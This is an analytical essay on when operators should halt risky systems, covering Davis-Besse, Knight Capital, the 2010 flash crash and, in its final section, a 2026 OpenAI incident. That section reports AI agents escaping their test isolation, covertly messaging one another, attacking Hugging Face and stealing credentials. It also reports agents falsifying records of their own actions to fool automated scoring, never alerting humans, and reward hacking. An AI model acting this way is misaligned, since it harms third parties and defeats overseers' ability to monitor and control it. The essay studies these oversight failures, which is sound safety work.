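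The NRC staff prepared an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for this inspection by December 31, 2001. According to a report by NIRS, an antinuclear group, cracks had already turned up at every similar American plant. FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait until its planned refueling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC shelved the order and accepted a shutdown on February 16.

This gave the company 47 of the 90 extra days it had wanted. A date so close to halfway between the two sides' positions looks more like a bargain than the result of a safety calculation, though that doesn't prove it was a bargain.

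The reactor shut down on February 16, according to NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, and workers began inspecting the nozzles. On March 7 FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had corroded all the way through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. It was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold the pressure by itself.

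Congress's audit office, the GAO (2004), called this the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. The plant had emergency pumps for such an accident, so a meltdown would not necessarily have followed, but the operators would have depended on those backups working.

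### Proof that only a shutdown could supply

The NRC's independent Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency appeared to have informally set an unreasonably high burden of proof for shutting down a plant. In his view, the staff wanted absolute proof of a safety problem, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that he also found the staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about what a shutdown would cost the owner.

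The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the whole Commission that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He called the delay slight. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) also reported a reasonable defense, that the agency's staff had considered only the cracked nozzles and would have shut the plant immediately if they had known about the hole.

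That defense is probably true, but it also shows what was wrong with waiting for proof. Nobody could inspect the nozzles properly while the reactor was running, so the staff needed evidence to order a shutdown but could get it only by ordering one. NASA's engineers faced a similar difficulty when managers asked them to show that pictures of Columbia's wing were necessary. The inspection at Davis-Besse also uncovered a worse problem than the one that had prompted it. When people demand proof of a particular danger before stopping, they leave out the chance that stopping will reveal one nobody has thought of.

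There had been earlier signs of corrosion. GAO reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector was shown during the 2000 refueling outage. The picture was a reason to be less confident about a lid that nobody had examined thoroughly since, though it would be unfair to expect the inspector to have inferred a hole from it.

GAO also concluded that the NRC had not made the decision in a credible way. The agency had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so its staff used guidance meant for changes to operating licenses. In its response to a draft of GAO's report, the agency complained that GAO had not given a balanced account of its actions (NRC, 2004).

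How much the delay mattered depends on how quickly the cavity grew. Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, describes corrosion over several years. If he is right, a December inspection would have found nearly the same hole, and the delay exposed the public to it for 47 more days. But another analysis concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, so much of the damage might have happened during the delay. NRC staff learned in 2007 that the plant's operator had commissioned that analysis for an insurance dispute, so the operator had a financial interest in the result.

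Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who often criticized the NRC, praises the agency for recognizing a safety problem and acting quickly on it. The staff suspected danger before anyone had seen the hole, and they drafted an order, but they gave up part of what they had asked for when the owner resisted.

### How likely must the harm be?

We can work out how much evidence should be enough to justify a halt. Let p be the probability of harm if the system keeps running, L the loss if the harm occurs, e the share of that loss that halting now would prevent, and C the cost of halting. Continuing has an average cost of

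p × L

Halting costs C for certain, plus whatever part of the loss it fails to prevent:

C + p × L × (1 − e)

Halting is cheaper on average when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p × L × e > C

Dividing by L × e gives the threshold probability:

p > C / (L × e)

This rule includes the loss from stopping in every case, while the earlier rule for alarms included it only when the alarm was false. This rule also allows for a halt that comes too late to prevent all of the harm. The two rules give almost the same answer when p is small and e is 1.

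Suppose a halt costs $1 million and would prevent an accident costing $1 billion. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.1 percent. Someone who won't stop until an accident is more likely than not is using a threshold 500 times as high, which would make sense only if halting cost $500 million. Requiring near certainty is even harder to justify, because a needless halt would have to be about as bad as the accident.

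The threshold rises as e falls. If halting would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 1 percent. If halting would prevent only a thousandth, the threshold is 100 percent, so stopping isn't worth the money even if the accident is certain. Waiting for better evidence is therefore expensive. If the chance of harm is 1 percent and a halt would prevent all of it, halting immediately saves $10 million on average and costs $1 million, for a net gain of $9 million.

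Now suppose the operator waits. There is a 2 percent chance that the evidence will get worse and raise the probability of harm to 50 percent. Otherwise, the alarm will turn out to be harmless. By then, halting would prevent only 1 percent of the loss. In the bad case, it would save $5 million on average and cost $1 million, for a net gain of $4 million. Since that case arises only 2 percent of the time, waiting is worth just $80,000 on average. The operator would avoid almost every needless halt but would be far worse off than if they had halted immediately.

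Piper Alpha provides a rough example of the threshold. The £2 billion loss was about $3.5 billion at 1988 exchange rates. If a summer shutdown cost $40 million to $80 million, it was worthwhile on financial grounds only if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by at least 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points. Few people would have put the risk that high in advance, so on these figures alone the decision to keep producing is easier to defend than it looks. The defence is weaker once the lives at stake are counted, along with the fact that the oil could be sold later.

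The case for stopping Claymore and Tartan that night was much stronger. If stopping had cost $4 million and prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would have been about 1.1 percent. The managers could see a platform burning at the other end of their pipeline, so they had enough reason to stop without knowing that the gas lines would burst.

### Many small alarms

The best objection to acting on small probabilities is that an operator who halts a thousand times a year, at $1 million each, will spend $1 billion, as much as the accident would cost. Part of the answer is that a thousand identical alarms multiply both sides of the formula by a thousand, which leaves the threshold unchanged. If each alarm has a 0.2 percent chance of being followed by an accident, the thousand halts prevent two $1 billion accidents on average, so they are worth their cost, and a company that can't afford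 them probably shouldn't be running the system.

But most alarms may fall well below the threshold, and the operator may not know which ones. Suppose the average chance of harm is 0.05 percent, or one accident for every 2,000 alarms. Stopping at every alarm would then cost twice as much as it saves.

The operator can do better with a quick check. Suppose it costs $10,000, detects 90 percent of the real dangers, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless alarms. The costs for a thousand alarms would be:

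| Policy | Halts and checks | Average accident losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at every alarm | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Never halt | $0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| Check every alarm, halt if flagged | $60 million | $50 million | $110 million |

So the objection is a good reason to sort alarms before halting, but not to demand proof. Even among the roughly 50 alarms that the check flags, fewer than one in a hundred is real, but stopping for all of them is still worthwhile.

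The check must also be fast. If it took so long that a halt could prevent only half of the loss, the total would rise to about $335 million, which is still better than never halting, but most of the benefit of a quicker check would be lost. C should also include any danger the halt itself creates, since shutting down and restarting machinery can cause accidents.

The formula also assumes that whoever decides cares about the whole loss. A company that expects to pay only 1 percent of a $1 billion accident, because neighbors, workers or insurers will bear the rest, has $10 million at stake. If it pays the full $1 million for a halt, its threshold for halting is a 10 percent chance of an accident instead of 0.1 percent. It may therefore ask for much stronger evidence than the public would want, even if it judges the odds correctly.

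## Software faster than its operators: Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a software fault made Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for. Knight had plenty of reason to stop, because it was losing its own money. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened at 9:30 a.m., but the trading continued for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million.

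The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement between Knight and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

### The eighth server

Knight used software called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders on August 1, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

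Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier part of SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, the old function would keep sending orders without limit if anything switched it on, though this did no harm for seven years.

Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent one order after another. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

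### Ninety-seven e-mails

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., some orders meant for early trading were affected by the same installation mistake, and an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. By the industry definition, they were not alarms. Anyone who opened one would have read that a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was disabled, which doesn't sound urgent. The SEC calls the e-mails only a "potential opportunity" to fix the fault before the opening.

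The e-mails would have been more useful after 9:30, when everyone knew something was wrong and needed to find out what. They named the faulty function, but nobody used them in the diagnosis.

### What the staff could see

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

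The unwanted shares collected in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could see that the account was growing but could not quickly tell why, because it held positions from several sources.

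### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, because the trouble had started on its first day of regular use. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so removing the new code let the flag switch on Power Peg there too.

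The operators at Three Mile Island also made things worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis. Their reactor needed cooling whatever they did, but Knight's staff could have ended the trading by disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges, without knowing which code was at fault.

Knight had no procedures for serious incidents, let alone a tested one for disconnecting. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, someone would have had to decide on the spot to interrupt customers' business, and trying to repair the system while it ran probably seemed less drastic. The SEC's findings do not include the staff's conversations, so we can't tell whether anyone suggested disconnecting.

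Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The company also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

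### The price of a minute

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had grown at a constant rate, halting earlier would have saved these amounts:

| Halt after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | None |

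The rate of loss was probably not constant. Removing the new code caused more servers to make unwanted trades, so later minutes may have cost more than earlier ones. Knight also had to close its positions afterward, and large positions are harder to close without moving the price. Both factors suggest that a halt at five minutes would have saved more than $409 million, although unusually heavy trading just after the opening could have reduced the saving.

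A default-to-stop rule that allowed 30 minutes for checking, as OpenAI's does, would have saved Knight only a third of its loss. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, about what Knight lost in 70 seconds of trading.

An automatic cutoff could have acted much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit within a second. A limit that low might have triggered the cutoff too often, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped SMARS after about 81 seconds, with a loss of roughly $14 million.

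Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and the SEC criticized it for not doing so. This would have distinguished the fault from a busy day more clearly, because heavy trading would raise both numbers, but only a fault would turn 212 customer orders into millions.

### A five-second pause

Two years earlier, an automatic halt had stopped trading in a falling market without anyone having to diagnose the cause. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell more than 5 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate the futures and stock markets. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

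*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded faster. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first but never held more than about 4,000. By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

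The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, then paused trading automatically. Its system was designed to prevent chain reactions among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. The system stopped all trades for five seconds if the next trades would set off enough of these orders to push the E-mini beyond a six-point range. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilized and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

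### How much the pause explains

According to the official report, as quoted by Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five-second pause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, goes further and credits the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally", but it runs the pause and so has an interest in crediting it. The SEC (2010) was more cautious, writing only that the rebound "begins with" the pause in a slide it presented that May.

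The timing supports the view that the pause ended the fall, because the E-mini reached its low in the second the pause began. But the pause starts only after an extreme fall, when prices may be about to rebound anyway. The same mechanism had stopped E-mini trading several times before, including in the autumn of 2008. Comparing those occasions with falls that just missed the trigger would be better evidence than the timing on a single afternoon.

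There are other reasons for doubt. *Rock around the Clock* (2014), which presents a computer model of fast and slow traders, attributes quick recoveries to a surge of orders from the fast traders and to how quickly they cancel old ones. Menkveld (2017) thinks the crash happened because arbitrage weakened. Arbitrageurs normally buy in a market where prices are low and resell in others, which connects a large seller to buyers in those other markets. Without them, the seller has to rely on buyers in its own market. On this account, the pause may have given buyers time to arrive, but it did not restore arbitrage between markets.

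According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original seller, a fund, also kept its program selling until 2:51, as the market rose. The recovery therefore depended on buyers coming back, which a pause could plausibly encourage. But FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the number of outstanding orders remained much lower than before. The pause probably helped end the fall in E-minis, but the evidence that it caused the whole recovery is much weaker.

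It also did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices, and some shares sold for a penny. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) points out that only a few trading venues had circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move. Most traders watched a combined data feed and didn't notice which venues had frozen.

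The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a disagreement over whether this helped, by giving buyers time to appear, or hurt, by sending sellers to exchanges with fewer buyers. Clapham, Gomber and Panz, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers*, later found that trading does not generally move elsewhere when the main market halts. They also found that a halt makes trading across several markets riskier for high-frequency firms, because the firms lose an important guide to the price.

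Another automatic halt had too high a threshold to help. The financial industry had adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after the 1987 crash, but it tripped only once before 2020, in 1997, according to the stock exchange IEX. In June 2010 the SEC approved a more sensitive rule for individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the rule halted a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Even this rule could miss a fault like Knight's, since a 10 percent move spread evenly over 45 minutes would not trip it.

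### The case for and against automatic triggers

When harm accumulates faster than people can diagnose its cause, human judgment cannot be the only trigger for a halt. In the timing inequality, diagnosis alone uses up the available time, so noticing the problem at once doesn't help. An automatic shutoff stops the harm first, and people can look for the cause afterward. The same argument supports terminating AI runs automatically.

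Automatic halts also have drawbacks. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* argues that very sensitive triggers can make matters worse when a quick fix would have solved the problem. A trading firm that suddenly loses its systems may be left holding shares it can't sell while their price falls. Knight would have faced some of this risk even with the $200 million limit. Some price falls are legitimate, and a halt prevents people from trading when they most want to.

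A limit that sometimes trips needlessly may still save the company money. Suppose a needless disconnection costs Knight $1 million in lost business, and a failure as bad as the one in 2012 happens once every ten years. The $200 million limit would then save about $446 million each decade, more than the cost of 44 false trips a year.

This calculation leaves out the people who depend on the service. Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in American-listed shares, so disconnecting the whole firm would have disrupted many investors who had nothing to do with the fault. SMARS, the faulty system, accounted for only about 1 percent or slightly more, so halting it alone would have been much less disruptive, if Knight could disconnect it separately.

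The length of a halt matters too. A five-second pause causes little disruption, and it suited the futures market because traders could use the time to change their orders. It would have been useless for SMARS, which would have resumed sending unwanted orders as soon as the pause ended. A system with an internal fault has to stay off until someone has found the fault or decided it is safe to restart. If Knight's staff had disconnected SMARS and then spent the same 45 minutes looking for the fault, customers would have had to wait or trade elsewhere, but the unwanted positions would have stopped growing.

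## Alerts and stop decisions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI had two weeks between a security alert on June 27, 2026, and the day its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, compared with the 45 minutes Knight Capital's staff had to stop their software. Responders traced the alert to a test of the agents' hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI meant the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another. But they got out of their permitted environment, and from July 11 to 13 about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, taking credentials, private data and source code. OpenAI did not connect this with its own tests until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

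OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August. The report's timeline is often exact to the minute, but the report gives few reasons for the decisions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

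### What staff saw and what they did

The last column counts from July 11, when the break-in at Hugging Face began.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did | Days before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | No response reported | 46 before |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network and exchanging messages | Advised that the test need not stop | 14 before |
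| July 5 | Someone had taken control of an internal service, which had failed the night before | Took the service offline and rebuilt it | 6 before |
| July 7 | The weaknesses they had found were closed | Resumed the tests | 4 before |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 6 after |
| July 19 | A new alert pointed to the same kind of test | Began stopping the tests | 8 after |
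| July 20 | The stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Blocked the test completely | 9 after |
| July 23 to 29 | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack | Shut down the main model and its relatives | 12 to 18 after |

So OpenAI began to halt the tests 54 days after a team first saw this behavior, and 22 days after the June alert.

### The sighting in May and the alert in June

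In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service OpenAI had provided for installing software. The first known note asked for a missing file. Around May 26, an internal team noticed the notes and the unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told. Stopping then might have meant interrupting the training of a new model, which could be expensive, but warning the people responsible for security would have taken almost no time or money.

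The notes may have looked fairly harmless, because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents and a request for a file doesn't look like an attack. But investigators later found that agents had used strangers' credentials that same day to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but it was misuse of another company's service more than six weeks before that attack.

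On June 27 a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders correctly linked the activity to a hacking test. They also found that the agents were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Signs of hacking may have seemed normal during a hacking test. The alert by itself could mean that the test was working as planned or that it had gone beyond its limits. But the responders already knew something that distinguished the two, since the agents weren't supposed to be communicating at all. At Enbridge, the analysts explained the alarms away with a diagnosis that missed the burst pipe. OpenAI's responders had a correct explanation, but it may have made the alert seem less serious than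 it was.

They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. Responders did not report evidence of this until July 5.

Stopping the test would have wasted some computing time and delayed the results. OpenAI does not say how much, but it could have run the test again. The results were also becoming less useful, because agents that were meant to work alone were helping each other.

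Suppose stopping would have cost $1 million and the July attack cost everyone involved $100 million. If stopping was certain to prevent the attack, a 1 percent chance of an attack would have justified stopping. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs, which started on or after July 7. Stopping the June run would have helped only if staff had used the time to work out what the agents were doing. If that gave them a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack, an attack would have had to be at least 10 percent likely to justify stopping. On these invented figures, the advice to continue is easier to defend than the failure to make sure senior staff understood what the responders had found.

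### Repair and restart

Late on July 4 the agents sent the shared service so much traffic that it failed. The next day responders found an unauthorized account and other evidence of an intruder with administrator control. They took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running by 1:16 a.m. on July 6 (all times are UTC), about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They closed the weaknesses they had found and reported the main one to the software's developer.

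When the hacking tests resumed on July 7, responders had known about the agents' message exchange since June 27. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of it or its significance. Similarly, the manager of the shuttle program never heard about the argument over the O-rings the night before Challenger's launch. In both cases, somebody who knew the details had treated the matter as settled at a lower level, although OpenAI's account does not show whether anyone tried to pass the information on.

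OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". Security staff normally respond to a break-in by closing the way in, and they expect this to keep the intruder out. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to launch many more of them on the same kind of task.

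During the weeks when agents were exchanging notes, OpenAI had also trained the main model involved. It later found that the training had sometimes rewarded the model for improvising ways to communicate and for probing the surrounding systems. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages, but the model kept what it had learned. Similarly, the reactor at Three Mile Island kept producing heat after it shut down.

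Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the restart, and that many ran for several days. The earliest runs in their data began at about 9 p.m. on July 7. Agents had reached the internet again by 12:06 a.m. on July 8, and they set up a new way to exchange messages that afternoon.

OpenAI could have restarted with a few hundred agents and had someone read their records before launching the rest. The agents took only hours to get out again, so a one-day trial might have exposed the problem, though a small group might not have found the way out. A longer suspension would have delayed the results OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, which could have set back safety somewhat as well as research. The trial would have avoided most of that delay.

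### The attack and the late halt

OpenAI's account lists no alert between the restart and July 19, so the people who could have stopped these agents seem to have received none in that period. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had too many alarms.

The agents first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server at 4:38 a.m. on July 11 and first ran their own commands there at 4:07 that afternoon. They went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. That is slow compared with Knight's trading software, and people could have intervened if they had been watching.

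The attack weakened sharply without any known decision by OpenAI to stop it. At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer.

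The alert that finally led OpenAI to halt the tests came at 12:03 p.m. on July 19. It concerned suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the tests at 5:37 p.m., 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

The agents did more damage while the responders investigated. By 2:43 p.m. they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Agents using a different model also regained administrator access that day with material left over from the earlier activity. One agent completed its assigned task at 5:34 p.m., three minutes before the responders began to stop the runs.

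OpenAI began the halt 11 days and 17 and a half hours after the agents reached the internet again on July 8. About 98 percent of that time passed before the alert. At Three Mile Island and Enbridge, by contrast, nearly all of the delay came after the first alarm. But if we count from June 27, OpenAI also had an early alarm, which its staff decided not to act on.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI then blocked the test altogether and cut off much of the research environment's network access.

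It took longer to shut down the models. By July 23 staff reported they had stopped all work involving the main model's family. On July 25 OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. But on July 29, ten days after the alert, staff shut down another, little-used version they had since found. One practical difficulty with switching off an AI is that someone has to know about every copy that is running.

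These last shutdowns were probably the most disruptive for OpenAI, since they interrupted research well beyond one test. By then the company had evidence that its models had attacked another business, so stopping was much easier to justify than in June.

### Safeguards that OpenAI had turned off

OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking. This was reasonable because the filters would have hidden what the models could do, but it left OpenAI depending on the isolated environment to contain them. Piper Alpha's crew also had a reason for switching the fire pumps to manual, and they too gave up a protection they later needed.

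In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tried using a second model to review risky actions before an agent carries them out. This second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. These are the company's own preliminary results, and it chose what to test after it knew what had gone wrong.

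The test required turning off filters that would block the agents, but OpenAI could still have monitored them. A monitor that only reads an agent's actions and alerts a person would hardly change the measurement, at least until somebody intervened. Claymore's rule for its fire pumps was a similar compromise. OpenAI already monitored the agents its staff used for programming, but had paid less attention to research runs.

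### Patterns that fit less well

There is little evidence that the incident as a whole was normalization of deviance. Staff noticed the agents' behavior several times in six weeks, but there is no record of a group first calling it a fault and then formally accepting it. When responders found the administrator accounts in July, they treated them as a serious breach.

The theory may apply better to cheating in general. Developers have long known that models exploit flaws in their tests, which is called reward hacking, and OpenAI says it occurs in all leading language models. Developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut. Staff who see many harmless shortcuts may be slow to notice when one involves breaking into something.

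Lack of authority to shut systems down was a smaller obstacle than on the North Sea platforms, since responders took a compromised service offline within a day. But OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause activity and who must approve a restart, which suggests that these roles were not clear enough. It is also building tools to stop all tests of a chosen kind at once.

There is no public evidence that the cost of stopping influenced the advice on June 27. It could have, but OpenAI's account does not include the staff's discussion or an estimate of the cost.

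### What the agents' records show

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could compare their actions with their stated reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had written that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents described their bad behavior openly, so a monitor would not have needed to infer it from subtle signs.

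None of the agents tried to alert a person. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents, less than half a percent, that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI could give agents a way to report problems, but these figures suggest few would use it without further training.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one known case. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggests that the falsifications were meant to fool the test's automatic scoring rather than human reviewers.

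OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately use. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries unless the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. A monitor that relies on a falsified record could miss the behavior it is meant to detect.

OpenAI could also have predicted where to look. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Closely monitoring runs on the unsolved tasks would have covered most of the trouble with about a fifth of the work of monitoring everything, if each task took the same amount of work to monitor.

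### What the outside investigators could not check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company covered June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 and the company's response were outside their remit. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They independently confirmed much of what the agents did, but the account of the staff's decisions in May, June and July comes mainly from OpenAI.

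OpenAI supplied the data for the report by Wijk and colleagues and could remove non-public information from it. They write that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about the draft.

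Their criticism of their own methods is more serious. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have recognized one. Its analysis may have made the agents seem less deceptive or better coordinated than they were.

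OpenAI did respond to some of these problems. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected, and later received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message exchange. They estimate that the larger set included the agents who sent well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, so their findings about the agents' communication are fairly reliable, even though they could not read most of the transcripts themselves.

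### Would the new monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be right, since the agents often stated plainly what they were doing. But OpenAI had already used knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring, and a known kind of misbehavior is easier to detect than a new one.

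If the page had come 24 hours before the breach and staff had responded as fast as they did on July 19, they would have begun to stop the tests about 18 hours before the breach. If they had responded as they did on June 27, the extra warning would have made no difference. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule makes the first outcome more likely.

OpenAI's estimate also doesn't include the number of false alarms. Suppose there were 20,000 agents and 1,200 of them misbehaved, about as many as used the main message exchange. A monitor that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce 1,080 true alarms and 188 false ones. About 85 percent of its alarms would be true, and staff would soon see that something was wrong.

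But in a more ordinary week, perhaps only 10 of the 20,000 agents would misbehave. The same monitor would then raise 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be true. Staff could have many such weeks before a bad one.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. No court has tested these allegations.

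OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight only partly excuses the delay, because its responders knew on June 27 that the agents were communicating. It is much less clear that they could have foreseen an attack on another company.

The two sides also describe the discovery differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert led it to stop the tests on July 19, and it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials the next day. Connecting the tests to the attack took evidence from both companies, but by OpenAI's account, it had begun stopping the tests before anyone made that connection.

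An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Even if other laboratories have the same problem, that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped these tests sooner.

*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. If so, agents had reached a government's data before OpenAI took the shared service offline on July 5. The timeline in OpenAI's August report doesn't mention this, but the report was about Hugging Face, so the omission doesn't show when the company found out.

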